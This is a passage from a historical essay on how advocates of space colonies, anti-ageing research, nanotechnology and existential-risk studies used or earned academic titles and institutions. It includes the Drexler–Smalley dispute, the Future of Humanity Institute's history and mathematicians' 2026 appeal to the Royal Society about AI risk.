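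O'Neill promoted the idea of space colonies on television talk shows and magazine covers throughout the 1970s, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Visioneers* (2013) recounts. His admirers founded the L5 Society, named after one of the points where the gravity of the Earth and Moon would help keep a colony in place. The Space Review describes the society as a grassroots organisation, in contrast to the more establishment National Space Institute, with which it later merged to form the National Space Society. O'Neill's work also attracted young engineers, including Drexler, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Visioneers*.

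Princeton had vouched for O'Neill as a physicist, and physics matters a lot to the design of a space colony. Physicists can calculate how fast a habitat must spin to imitate gravity, for example, or how much sunlight it can collect. Physics is much less help in estimating what the colony would cost, whether its crops would survive or whether anyone would want to stay. A reader could reasonably trust O'Neill's calculations more because of his professorship, while giving it almost no weight on the other questions.

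The arrangement suited the movement because no appointment panel had to agree that space colonies were a serious subject. The L5 Society's members didn't need university posts of their own because O'Neill, whose ideas had brought them together, already had one. It is hard to say how much his title contributed, since he also had detailed designs and a talent for publicity, and there is no similar campaign led by someone without a professorship to compare his with.

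### De Grey's job and doctorate

In the early 2000s, Aubrey de Grey became one of the best-known advocates of a cure for ageing. Journalists routinely linked him to Cambridge. Live Science called him a "Cambridge University aging researcher", and Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?* (2006) presented him as a biogerontologist (a biologist who studies ageing) at the university. Some people took him for a professor of genetics, according to Popular Science's *The Prophet of Immortality* (2005).

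Cambridge employed de Grey to look after a database, though accounts differ slightly about his title. Popular Science describes him as a half-time research associate who managed genetic data on fruit flies, a job he got in 1992 when his wife's boss needed someone who understood both computers and biology. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland, who profiled him in MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (2005), calls him the computer support for a genetics team and says his official workspace was a corner of its small laboratory. The gerontologist Richard Faragher wrote to *Times Higher Education* that de Grey worked as "a computer associate for a fruit-fly database, nothing more".

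De Grey talked openly to both magazines about his day job. But he signed papers such as *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006) with the address "Department of Genetics, University of Cambridge". He did work there, and researchers normally list their workplace this way, but a reader could easily have assumed that the department employed him to study ageing.

Cambridge did, however, examine de Grey on ageing for his doctorate. *Times Higher Education* wrongly gave its subject as computer engineering. According to *Popular Science*, he submitted a book about mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. His *The Mitochondrial Free Radical Theory of Aging* (1999) proposed that the build-up of mutations in mitochondrial DNA largely determines how fast people age. A *Book review* (2000) in the journal *Biogerontology* called it "an impressive treatise".

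The University of Cambridge's *Approved for degrees, certificates, and diplomas* (2000) lists de Grey's doctorate under the Special Regulations, which allow some graduates to submit published work instead of completing a supervised course of research. The university's *Guide for Applicants* (2024) requires the same standard as for an ordinary thesis, and its *PhD under Special Regulations* says that two examiners question the candidate in person. Popular Science calls this route a shortcut, but if the rules in 2000 were similar to these recent ones, de Grey passed a proper test.

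However, the test did not cover the programme that made him famous, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). By Nuland's account, de Grey had the idea behind it in July 2000, after publishing the book. SENS divides ageing into seven kinds of damage: lost cells, unwanted cells, mutations in chromosomes, mutations in mitochondria, waste inside cells, waste outside them, and unwanted bonds between proteins. De Grey proposed to repair all seven without first fully understanding how they arise. In his plan, early treatments would keep people alive until better ones arrived, and he thought average lifespans might eventually reach 5,000 years.

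The book dealt with one of these seven kinds of damage, and the plan depends on all seven repairs working. Suppose, for illustration, that each repair independently has an 80% chance of success. The chance that all seven work is then 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If a reader raises the figure for mitochondria to 95% because of the doctorate, the overall chance rises only to about 25%. Even that increase is generous, because the book explained how mitochondrial damage might cause ageing, which doesn't show that anyone can repair it.

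### How judges assessed the anti-ageing programme

In July 2005 *Technology Review* offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist with publications on ageing who showed that de Grey's programme was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". According to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*, the magazine promised half the money, and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, promised the rest. Later that year, a group of scientists wrote in *EMBO Reports* that the programme was "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists, as quoted in Technoccult's *The fight to end aging gains legitimacy funding* (2008).

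Five teams entered the competition, and three entries met its terms. The most prominent was *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, by Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues. Eight of its nine authors worked at the University of Washington, the University of Massachusetts Medical School or the Buck Institute for Age Research, mostly in departments or institutes close to the subject. Their job titles were more impressive than de Grey's, but the judges did not rule against him.

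The five judges decided in 2006 that nobody had won. Live Science reports that they did not consider SENS science, because experiments could not yet test it, but did not consider it complete fantasy either. A majority thought that Estep and colleagues should have assessed it as an engineering project. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, wrote that he had "no confidence that they understand engineering", according to *On the SENS Challenge Result*, a post on Fight Aging!, a pro-longevity blog. The geneticist Craig Venter thought that the critics had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion and that its supporters had not made a compelling case for it. The magazine still paid Estep and colleagues some money for careful scholarship. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), Estep rejected the decision and continued to call SENS pseudoscience.

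De Grey had a very low bar to clear, because the critics had to prove that SENS did not even deserve an argument, and a proposal can deserve an argument and still be almost certainly wrong. Besides Brooks and Venter, the panel included a former technology chief of Microsoft and two physicians who ran companies. They were eminent, but in robotics, genomics, software and medical technology rather than the biology of ageing. Their eminence may have qualified them to recognise a reasonable engineering plan, but it was a weaker reason to trust them on whether it would work biologically.

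Other evidence about de Grey's work was easy to find and more useful than his address. Established researchers, including the biochemist Bruce Ames and the demographer Jay Olshansky, had put their names to some of his papers and letters. Olshansky told Nuland that he disagreed with de Grey's conclusions but that the field needed him. In 2004 the US National Institute on Aging helped pay for a workshop that de Grey organised on removing waste from cells. This suggests that some specialists found him worth talking to, but few believed the whole plan.

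### A university in name

De Grey worked for a real university, but Singularity University was not one, despite its name. The inventor Ray Kurzweil announced the venture in a 2009 talk, and it leased its campus from NASA. AVNetwork's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems* reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg article that summed up the pitch as "Forget accredited graduate schools". The venture still called its main course the Graduate Studies Program.

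Singularity University doesn't offer degrees, and it has no accreditation, the outside approval that American colleges need for other institutions to recognise their degrees. People who complete its executive programme get a certificate. Its *Does Singularity offer degrees and accreditation?* advises anyone who wants academic credit to negotiate with their own university.

Singularity University is legally a company. It started as a nonprofit and began converting to a for-profit company in 2012, according to *Singularity Group* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018), Rob Nail, then its chief executive, described it as Singularity Education Group, a California benefit corporation operating under the name Singularity University. A benefit corporation is a business that commits itself to a public benefit as well as to profit. The company registered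 "Singularity University" as a trademark in October 2025, according to TrademarkDir's *SINGULARITY UNIVERSITY*.

California's existing rule lets a private institution call itself a university if it awards master's or doctor's degrees, if the state's Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education has previously approved it, or if it adds other words that stop the name from misleading anyone. In April 2026 the bureau proposed to require accreditation as well and to drop the exception for added words. The bureau's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026) also covers abbreviations, because a "U" in a name can make a school seem legitimate in the same way. Schools that already use the word could keep it unless they changed their names.

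According to the proposal, only three of the 106 bureau-approved institutions that call themselves universities offer no graduate degrees. People in California therefore have good reason to expect a university to award graduate degrees, and an exception can mislead them. The proposal doesn't mention Singularity and isn't evidence that the company has broken any rule. Singularity also calls its teachers "faculty". No university appointed them, so the title shows only that the company wanted them to teach.

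### Protection and borrowed authority

Universities examine a person before granting a secure post, then leave that person free to choose what to write about. Defenders of such posts can argue that this is right, because nobody can examine a new subject before someone has worked on it. If O'Neill had needed his department's approval for each new topic, his work on space colonies might have been delayed for a long time. De Grey blamed the career ladder for timid research on ageing, telling Nuland that "High-risk fields are not the most conducive to getting promoted quickly," but a full professor with tenure can do without promotion.

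De Grey had protection without a secure academic post. He told Popular Science that he could offend anyone he liked because he never applied for grants and his salary came from work unrelated to his theories. But he had no laboratory or research staff, so he had to persuade other people to do the experiments. John Archer, a Cambridge professor, liked the idea of using soil bacteria to clear waste from ageing cells, but couldn't find enough time away from his funded research and young family to prepare a grant application. A chair would have given de Grey more than protection, because professors can usually raise money for their own ideas and supervise students to work on them.

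Critics worry about how this arrangement affects everyone else. Publishers and journalists mention a post because it makes people pay attention, and they rarely explain what the holder did to earn it. This can draw attention away from specialists in the subject. Faragher complained that British gerontologists had held a public event to present six years of research by dozens of scientists, and that no reporter from *Times Higher Education* came, although the paper had just run a long feature on de Grey. The paper might have ignored the event anyway, but newspapers have limited space for ageing research, and an apparent Cambridge authority who promises lifespans of 800 years is likely to get much of it.

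Both sides seem to be right. A post's salary and security protect the work, and the title under the author's name gives it authority. Haldane would have been just as safe if his publisher had left his readership off the title page. The protection may even depend on readers not treating a post as an endorsement, because if the public held Princeton responsible for every proposal its professors made, Princeton would have a strong reason to control what they proposed.

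O'Neill's physics was relevant to part of his plan, so leaving titles out altogether would go too far. A more exact description would solve most of the problem. "A Princeton physicist who has taken up space colonies" is only a few words longer than "a Princeton professor", and it lets the reader judge how much of the argument his training covers.

### What a reader may infer from each title

A chair is strong evidence that its holder has done good research in a discipline. It supports a speculative claim only as far as the claim depends on that discipline. The selection committee may have weighed speculative work that came before the appointment, but it can't have weighed work that came later, as O'Neill's did. A named post deserves the same weight as an unnamed one of the same rank.

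A fellowship's research plan matters more than its title. If the plan was about the speculative subject, the fellowship shows that a committee thought the project promising enough to fund, not that it thought the conclusions were true. A research associate post shows that someone with a grant found the person useful for a particular project, so a reader needs to know what the project was. A visiting title mainly shows that someone in the department wanted the visitor there.

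A doctorate is evidence that examiners accepted one piece of work, whose title is usually easy to look up. XPRIZE's *Aubrey de Grey, PhD* correctly lists the subject of de Grey's doctorate as biology. The degree supports his standing as a theorist of mitochondrial ageing, but not a forecast of 5,000-year lives.

A university support job is not evidence for or against the holder's research. Cambridge hired de Grey to run a database, so his job there shouldn't change a reader's opinion of SENS. The relevant evidence is in his papers, his book and his critics' replies.

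## How researchers separate serious from unserious work on future technology

The judges of the SENS challenge had to decide whether de Grey's plan deserved a learned debate. Editors, funders and heads of department make similar decisions all the time, mostly without a written rule. The US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, although philosophers have never agreed on a definition of science that would justify the difference.

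In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) uses the term "boundary-work" for how scientists exclude other activities from science by attributing selected characteristics to it, such as a method or a set of values. They choose different characteristics for different opponents. For example, John Tyndall, who promoted science in Victorian England, stressed observation and useful facts when he compared science with religion, and abstract theory when he compared it with engineering.

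Gieryn connects boundary-work with three aims. Scientists may want to expand their authority, as Tyndall did when he challenged the clergy's claim that public prayer could end epidemics. They may also want to expel rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists, or to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for any harm that follows from research. In 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to restrict publications that might help the Soviet military, a National Academy of Sciences panel separated basic research at universities from its technological uses and blamed leaks mainly on equipment sales and spying. But when it discussed funding, the panel linked the two, reminding legislators how much technology owes to basic research.

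Gieryn's example of expulsion is phrenology, the practice of judging character from bumps on the skull. Much of the public regarded George Combe, its main champion in Edinburgh, as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists objected that he had religious and political ambitions, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion because no anatomist would back him. Combe replied that the experts had made up their minds in advance, and compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Psychologists later adopted some of phrenology's ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist.

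The anatomists had professional reasons to want Combe out, since phrenology threatened their reputations and their share of the curriculum. But phrenology was also wrong. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, which was supposed to control sexual activity, is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. People can have a professional interest in a dispute and still have the better argument. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn finds no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else, so each dispute has to be examined separately.

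### Drexler's doctorate

Eric Drexler, one of the young engineers drawn to O'Neill's space colonies, popularised the word "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined assemblers, machines too small to see that would position molecules precisely enough to build almost anything. They would make goods without pollution, greatly extend people's lives and open up the solar system, but Drexler warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, to prepare society for such technologies.

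In 1991 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave Drexler a doctorate for *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, a thesis of nearly 500 pages. MIT's library lists it under the Department of Architecture, with Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, as the advisor. The thesis is not about architecture, and the listing is probably due to Minsky's position at MIT's Media Lab, which belongs to the School of Architecture and Planning. No existing department covered Drexler's subject, but Minsky was eminent enough to get the thesis placed in one.

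Drexler's doctorate is better evidence about speculative work than O'Neill's chair or de Grey's degree, because his thesis was about the machines he was promoting. It is less useful for judging whether the chemistry was right, since the record lists a computer scientist and an architecture department. Minsky was also a sympathiser. He had written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, and the heading of his talk *Virtual Molecular Reality* (1995) lists him as an advisor to the Foresight Institute.

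Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to use Drexler's word, "nanotechnology," for their own work. To the MIT chemist Rick Danheiser, for instance, it meant synthetic organic chemistry, which was already a large and respectable field. Drexler eventually called his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a feature in the American Chemical Society's magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, printed four letters between them.

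Chemists normally control a reaction indirectly. They dissolve the ingredients, choose a temperature and perhaps a catalyst, and let heat jostle the molecules until they meet. Drexler proposed to control where they meet. A tiny arm would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object being built, so that a bond formed only there. He called this mechanosynthesis. In the reaction he illustrated for the magazine, a tool pushes a carbon atom into a double bond on the object, twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the atom to the tool, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the atom attached to the object.

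Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers could not work. He reasoned that a reaction involves several atoms at once, so an assembler would need several "fingers" to control them. These fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, since an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already attached to one another, so an arm that holds the molecule doesn't need to hold each atom separately. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells.

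Smalley responded to this comparison by arguing that an assembler using something like enzymes would need water, and then it couldn't make silicon, steel, copper or most other materials of modern technology. If it worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a vast area of chemistry that everyone else had missed. The Foresight Institute later presented Smalley's letter as an admission that assemblers could do precise chemistry. That reading is generous to Drexler, because Smalley accepted the point only to show how little such an assembler could make.

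In his next letter, Drexler said that his "nanofactories" would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors would bring the parts together, and most unwanted reactions would not happen because the molecules would never touch. Chemical groups placed next to the reacting ones could do much of what a solvent or a catalyst does. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or make something else.

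Smalley made his best argument in the last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. For example, two molecules of ten atoms each have 60 coordinates in total, three for every atom. A rigid arm directly controls only six, three for position and three for angle, and the right product forms only if the other 54 also change correctly. Drexler was in effect relying on existing bonds to keep most of the atoms in place, and on designers to choose reactions in which the rest would move correctly on their own. They therefore disagreed about how many such reactions exist. Drexler expected enough to run a factory, whereas Smalley expected "a very, very short list".

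Reliability also matters because an assembler would have to perform so many steps. Suppose building an object takes a million steps, each with a one in a million chance of going wrong. The chance of a perfect object is then 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. If the error rate is one in ten thousand, that chance is practically zero. Drexler expected reactions as reliable as the switches in a computer, and designs that could tolerate some faulty parts. He supported this with calculations but did not have a working machine.

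### How far chemistry settled the dispute

Drexler did better on several narrow points. Smalley had attacked fingers that Drexler's designs didn't use, and he was wrong that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports that Drexler wrote to the magazine in June 2004 that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the argument about water. But refuting a proof of impossibility doesn't produce a working design, so Smalley could still fairly ask for a list of reactions that worked.

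The letters also show how unequal the two men were. Drexler wrote to "Prof. Smalley", who answered "Dear Eric" and told him he was living in "a pretend world". The blog post *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003) described Smalley as sounding like a professor scolding a student. Drexler's followers were no more polite, and called Smalley a dinosaur.

Smalley was trying to expel a rival and also to protect his field. He had spent a decade campaigning for a national research programme, and he feared that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against it. If self-replicating machines were impossible, nobody could blame chemists for bringing them closer. He ended his last letter by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children, and asked other chemists to help him reassure them.

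Drexler did boundary-work of his own. He told Smalley that his questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering", where Smalley's Nobel Prize in chemistry gave him less authority. He also traced his ideas to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, much as Combe had invoked Galileo.

Federal funding went to Smalley's side of the debate. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in 2000, coordinated federal research on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. It covered materials, electronics, sensors and medicine, including the carbon nanotubes that Smalley studied, but had no programme to build assemblers. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), published on the same day as the exchange, already described national policy as excluding assemblers, so the exchange cannot have caused their exclusion. Smalley's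 2001 article and his campaigning may have contributed to it.

Drexler may even have helped to raise the money. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians who talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential had his molecular manufacturing in mind, rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. Smalley himself told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology. As with phrenology, the established field kept some of the outsider's ideas without accepting him as a member, and in this case it also kept his word for them.

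In his letters, Drexler had twice called for an independent scientific review. The US National Research Council published something close to one in 2006, as part of a wider review of the initiative. Its committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient this kind of manufacturing might become, and recommended paying for experiments that could be linked to the theory. Both men had made stronger claims than that. The chemistry known in 2003 was a good enough reason not to spend a large part of the budget on assemblers, but it didn't justify treating the whole subject as nonsense. People probably treated it that way more because of Smalley's standing and his worries about funding than because of his chemistry.

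### Transhumanism and its journal

Drexler later found a better reception at Oxford. Sandberg includes a photograph of him at a Future of Humanity Institute seminar in May 2012, where he, Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch discussed how to analyse the limits of technological progress. Bostrom had also struggled to be taken seriously, as a transhumanist, and had tried to overcome this by adopting scholarly conventions.

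The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had helped to found, started the peer-reviewed *Journal of Transhumanism*. It was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a title that authors could list among their publications without seeming to declare allegiance to a movement. In 2005 Bostrom published a history of transhumanist thought there. He traced the movement's ideas through Haldane and Bernal back to the Enlightenment and the Renaissance, which gave it the respectable predecessors that Frickel and Gross say a movement needs. He also wrote that the association's founders had wanted a more mature transhumanism, free of the cultishness that some critics saw in earlier groups. This was boundary-work within the movement, because it separated the scholarly transhumanists from the others.

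The journal gave transhumanists a place to develop arguments in detail and cite one another. But an association can start a journal and choose its referees without persuading anyone outside the association. A sceptical philosopher has much less reason to take an article seriously if sympathetic reviewers approved it than if it appeared in a journal with no stake in the subject.

### From human enhancement to existential risk

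Human enhancement means using technology to improve people's abilities beyond what health requires. It was the part of transhumanism closest to an existing academic subject, medical ethics. The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement. By about 2010 the institute was winding down this work and turning towards catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence.

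Sandberg collects the institute's public descriptions of its mission, mostly from old copies of its website:

| Date | What the institute said it would do |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition" |
| October 2007 | study how technology "may affect the human condition in fundamental ways" |
| October 2008 | "bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity" |
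| October 2010 | bring "careful thinking" to questions about humanity and its prospects |
| October 2011 | "clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future" |
| 2016 | "shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future" |
| 2017 | explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future" |
| 2020 | explore what people can do now for "a flourishing long-term future" |

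None of these statements mentions transhumanism, enhancement or existential risk by name. The first comes closest to transhumanism because it refers to changing human beings. Two years later, the statement referred only to the human condition, and by October 2008 that reference was gone too. The new statement promised excellent scholarship but did not specify a subject, and Sandberg himself calls it "blander".

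Someone who suspects that the institute changed only its label can point to the dates. The website dropped its references to changing people about two years before the enhancement research began to wind down. Staff also described the institute in less detached terms in private than on the website. In 2011 the website called it a leading research centre for big-picture questions, while at a strategy meeting that year staff said it was "primarily about improving the future of humanity". They did not note until 2014 that perhaps they should add "understanding". Critics who tie existential-risk research to eugenics go further and see the old programme continuing under a new name.

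Sandberg attributes the shift to a change in priorities. He writes that enhancement still interested academics and the public, but that its likely effects over the coming years had come to seem minor compared with those of catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. The institute was moving from a subject that had already won it a European grant to subjects that were harder to place in a discipline, so it seems unlikely that it was seeking respectability. In 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on the technical side of making artificial intelligence safe, which is very different from writing about the ethics of memory-enhancing drugs.

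Funding complicates both readings. Sandberg recalls that the enhancement project had to satisfy its funders while protecting work on the questions that the staff "were really interested in". The early emphasis on enhancement may therefore partly reflect what the European Union would fund, and the later shift may partly reflect what the researchers did once they had more freedom. Bostrom had already published his paper on existential risk in 2002, before the institute existed.

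Sandberg was an insider writing as the institute closed, so his account deserves some suspicion. Still, a change of label alone doesn't easily explain the hiring. The institute changed its research priorities, and it separately learned to describe itself in language that would not alarm a philosophy faculty. These changes overlapped, but the mission statements are good evidence only of the second, because they show how the institute wanted to be seen. To learn what it worked on, a reader has to look at its staff and papers.

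### The mathematicians' appeal to the Royal Society

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern" about what the pace of AI development meant for "humanity and civilisation". Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). The Oxford mathematician Green (2026) announced the appeal in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, a post on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians. The post's title uses the term "existential risk", which came from a transhumanist journal.

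According to a Ukrainian summary, Коваленко's *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (2026), the signatories wanted the society to publicly recognise an emergency and use its authority to convince the government and the media. They did not propose a plan for regulation or ask for a moratorium.

The mathematicians also did some boundary-work to protect their own credibility. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. Green explains that this matters because people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, whereas mathematicians "can see independently" that the speed of development is worrying. Tao supported the appeal but could not be an original signatory because he had collaborated with the industry. The rule made the group more credible to outsiders but excluded some of the people who knew the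 systems best.

Mathematicians are well placed to judge whether a computer has solved a hard mathematical problem. According to Коваленко, the signatories then reasoned that similar progress was likely in cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical agents. This extends their authority into other fields, as Tyndall extended the authority of science, and it needs evidence beyond their fellowships. A model can practise mathematics quickly because a computer can check its proofs. Biological experiments take longer and often fail for practical reasons, so models might improve more slowly in biology.

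On 29 October, Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened a society meeting on mathematics in the age of AI. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) reports that about 300 people attended in London and another 700 online, and adds that it is unclear whether the signatories had a conference in mind. The society's report on the meeting, quoted in *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) on the blog Number 10, introduces its subject as how researchers carry out, understand and share mathematics. This subject is much narrower than the survival of civilisation, and nobody would question the mathematicians' right to speak on it.

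### Academic argument or visible progress

The timing suggests that AI progress was the main reason these mathematicians wrote. Philosophers had been publishing arguments about the dangers of machine intelligence for more than twenty years, but the 42 fellows wrote only after AI had transformed their own subject. Luckhurst quotes them as saying that in three months the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models had gone from the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. One example was an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

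But progress alone doesn't explain why they were worried about humanity, since other mathematicians responded to the same progress by fearing for their profession or welcoming a new tool. Five days earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had published their own declaration, which objected to a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their discipline (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, saw the progress as part of the long history of new methods of proof, and predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well" (Proofs and Prompts, 2026, *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*).

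An argument that better theorem-proving points to a danger of extinction also needs the claim that very capable systems would be hard to control, or that people would use them to do enormous harm. Academic writers had developed arguments for such claims long before 2026. The signatories may have got them from this literature or from AI executives, whose warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade had been in the news. In October, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body amid concern about cyberattacks (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight body*, The News International, 2026).

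Most likely, the arguments came first and persuaded relatively few people, and then visible progress made it hard to deny one of their premises, that AI could improve very quickly. A proof about fluids adds no support for the other premises. AI's progress also hasn't helped every subject that was once discussed on the same mailing list as AI risk. Solving problems in mathematics doesn't show that Drexler's assemblers would work, or that people should want to become something more than human.

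## What a research centre does: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2020

One research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, produced a good part of the academic writing on dangerous machine intelligence years before the mathematicians wrote to the Royal Society. Movements can also work through a department, a think tank or a network. A department has to keep teaching its discipline, so it usually replaces a retiring specialist in ancient philosophy with another one. A research centre can change its subject whenever its staff find a better one, although its money often runs out after a few years. A think tank can change subject too, but it normally has no host university and writes mainly for governments. A network like the Extropians' mailing list costs almost nothing to run, but its members have to earn a living some other way.

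The institute had some features of each. Its staff published in philosophy journals, briefed officials and kept in touch with many associates elsewhere. Unlike the mailing list, the institute could pay people to work on the subject full-time, and they could publish the results with an Oxford affiliation.

Most of the detail about the institute's history comes from Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed. Oxford's repository describes Sandberg's report as an oral history. Journalists, funders and the university's pages support the report's main dates and sums, but some of them assign credit differently.

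### How Bostrom found a donor

According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, he finished his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, lectured at Yale for two years and joined Oxford's Philosophy Faculty in 2003 on a British Academy fellowship that ended in 2005. The New Republic's *The Scientists Preparing for The Apocalypse* reports that he expected to study existential risk alongside a job teaching philosophy.

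Then Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. According to institute legend, Oxford also seated him next to Martin at a dinner, and Martin was captivated. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, treats this story with caution. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and could not remember which dinner happened when, and Martin had died in 2013.

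Published figures for Martin's gift vary. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, gives £60 million, or $100 million. Ough gives more than £70 million, and The New Republic gives $150 million. The highest figure probably combines two gifts, because the Oxford Martin School's *Challenge success* describes a $100 million endowment in 2005 and a later pledge of $50 million. On any of these figures, the institute received only a small share. Its first grant was £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, about 2% of a gift of £60–70 million.

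The gift created the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School. According to CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, the school had a small central staff and a changeable set of research institutes, most of which received three years of funding based on a project outline. Most of the other institutes took on more specific problems, such as ageing or the environment, while Bostrom's was to look for long-term, overarching ones.

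This made it easy for Oxford to agree. The philosophers gave up no existing post, so this was layering in Jappe and Heinze's sense, and the Oxford Martin School could let the institute lapse after three years if it came to nothing. In *Ideas into action*, the School calls itself a "kickstarter" for experimental research. A start on these terms shows that a donor and some administrators thought the subject worth a small risk, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Philosophy Faculty thought.

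Oxford made Bostrom a professor in 2008, six years after he began publishing on human extinction, so whoever approved the title could take that work into account. O'Neill was already a professor when he took up space colonies.

### Four researchers and their obligations

At first the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They worked on temporary contracts, had no teaching duties, and shared an unattractive office block with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a slightly older centre under Savulescu. The Uehiro Centre was a respectable neighbour, and the researchers could class their odder topics as practical ethics. In April 2006 Bostrom wrote that the institute would choose questions that were "amenable to analysis" and whose answers would most help humanity to navigate its future.

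In practice, the institute had less freedom to choose. It had to meet the EU's terms for the enhancement project and appoint researchers through panels that included outside academics, who had to be able to understand a candidate's work. Sandberg quotes a complaint from the period that the shortage of private money forced staff to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work.

The need to satisfy philosophers probably improved some of the work, such as the "reversal test", which Bostrom and Toby Ord published in 2006 in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy. The test applies to people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they imply that the present level is about the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Unless they can explain why, for instance by arguing that the change itself would be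 dangerous, they probably just prefer things as they are. A philosopher with no interest in transhumanism can follow and criticise this argument, which helps transhumanists only by removing one objection.

By July 2007, less than two years after it opened, the institute counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. This is a lot for four salaried researchers, but the numbers should be read with care. Bostrom's own publication list includes his history of transhumanism in one journal and a short version in both another journal and a book. It also mixes papers in *Nature* and *Ethics* with papers in journals that few philosophers read.

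### Turning catastrophic risk into a field

People had worried about human extinction long before the institute existed. The philosopher John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees had both written books about it, while specialists in asteroids, epidemics and nuclear war worked separately and had little reason to meet. Bostrom had named the worst of these dangers "existential risks" in a 2002 paper, and the institute then began bringing the specialists together.

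Bostrom and Rafaela Hillerbrand organised a workshop on existential risk around autumn 2007, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. A much larger conference on global catastrophic risks followed in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI from the Extropians' list who had no academic post. The day after it ended, a separate workshop discussed the implications for policy. The institute published an account of that discussion as a technical report, *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008).

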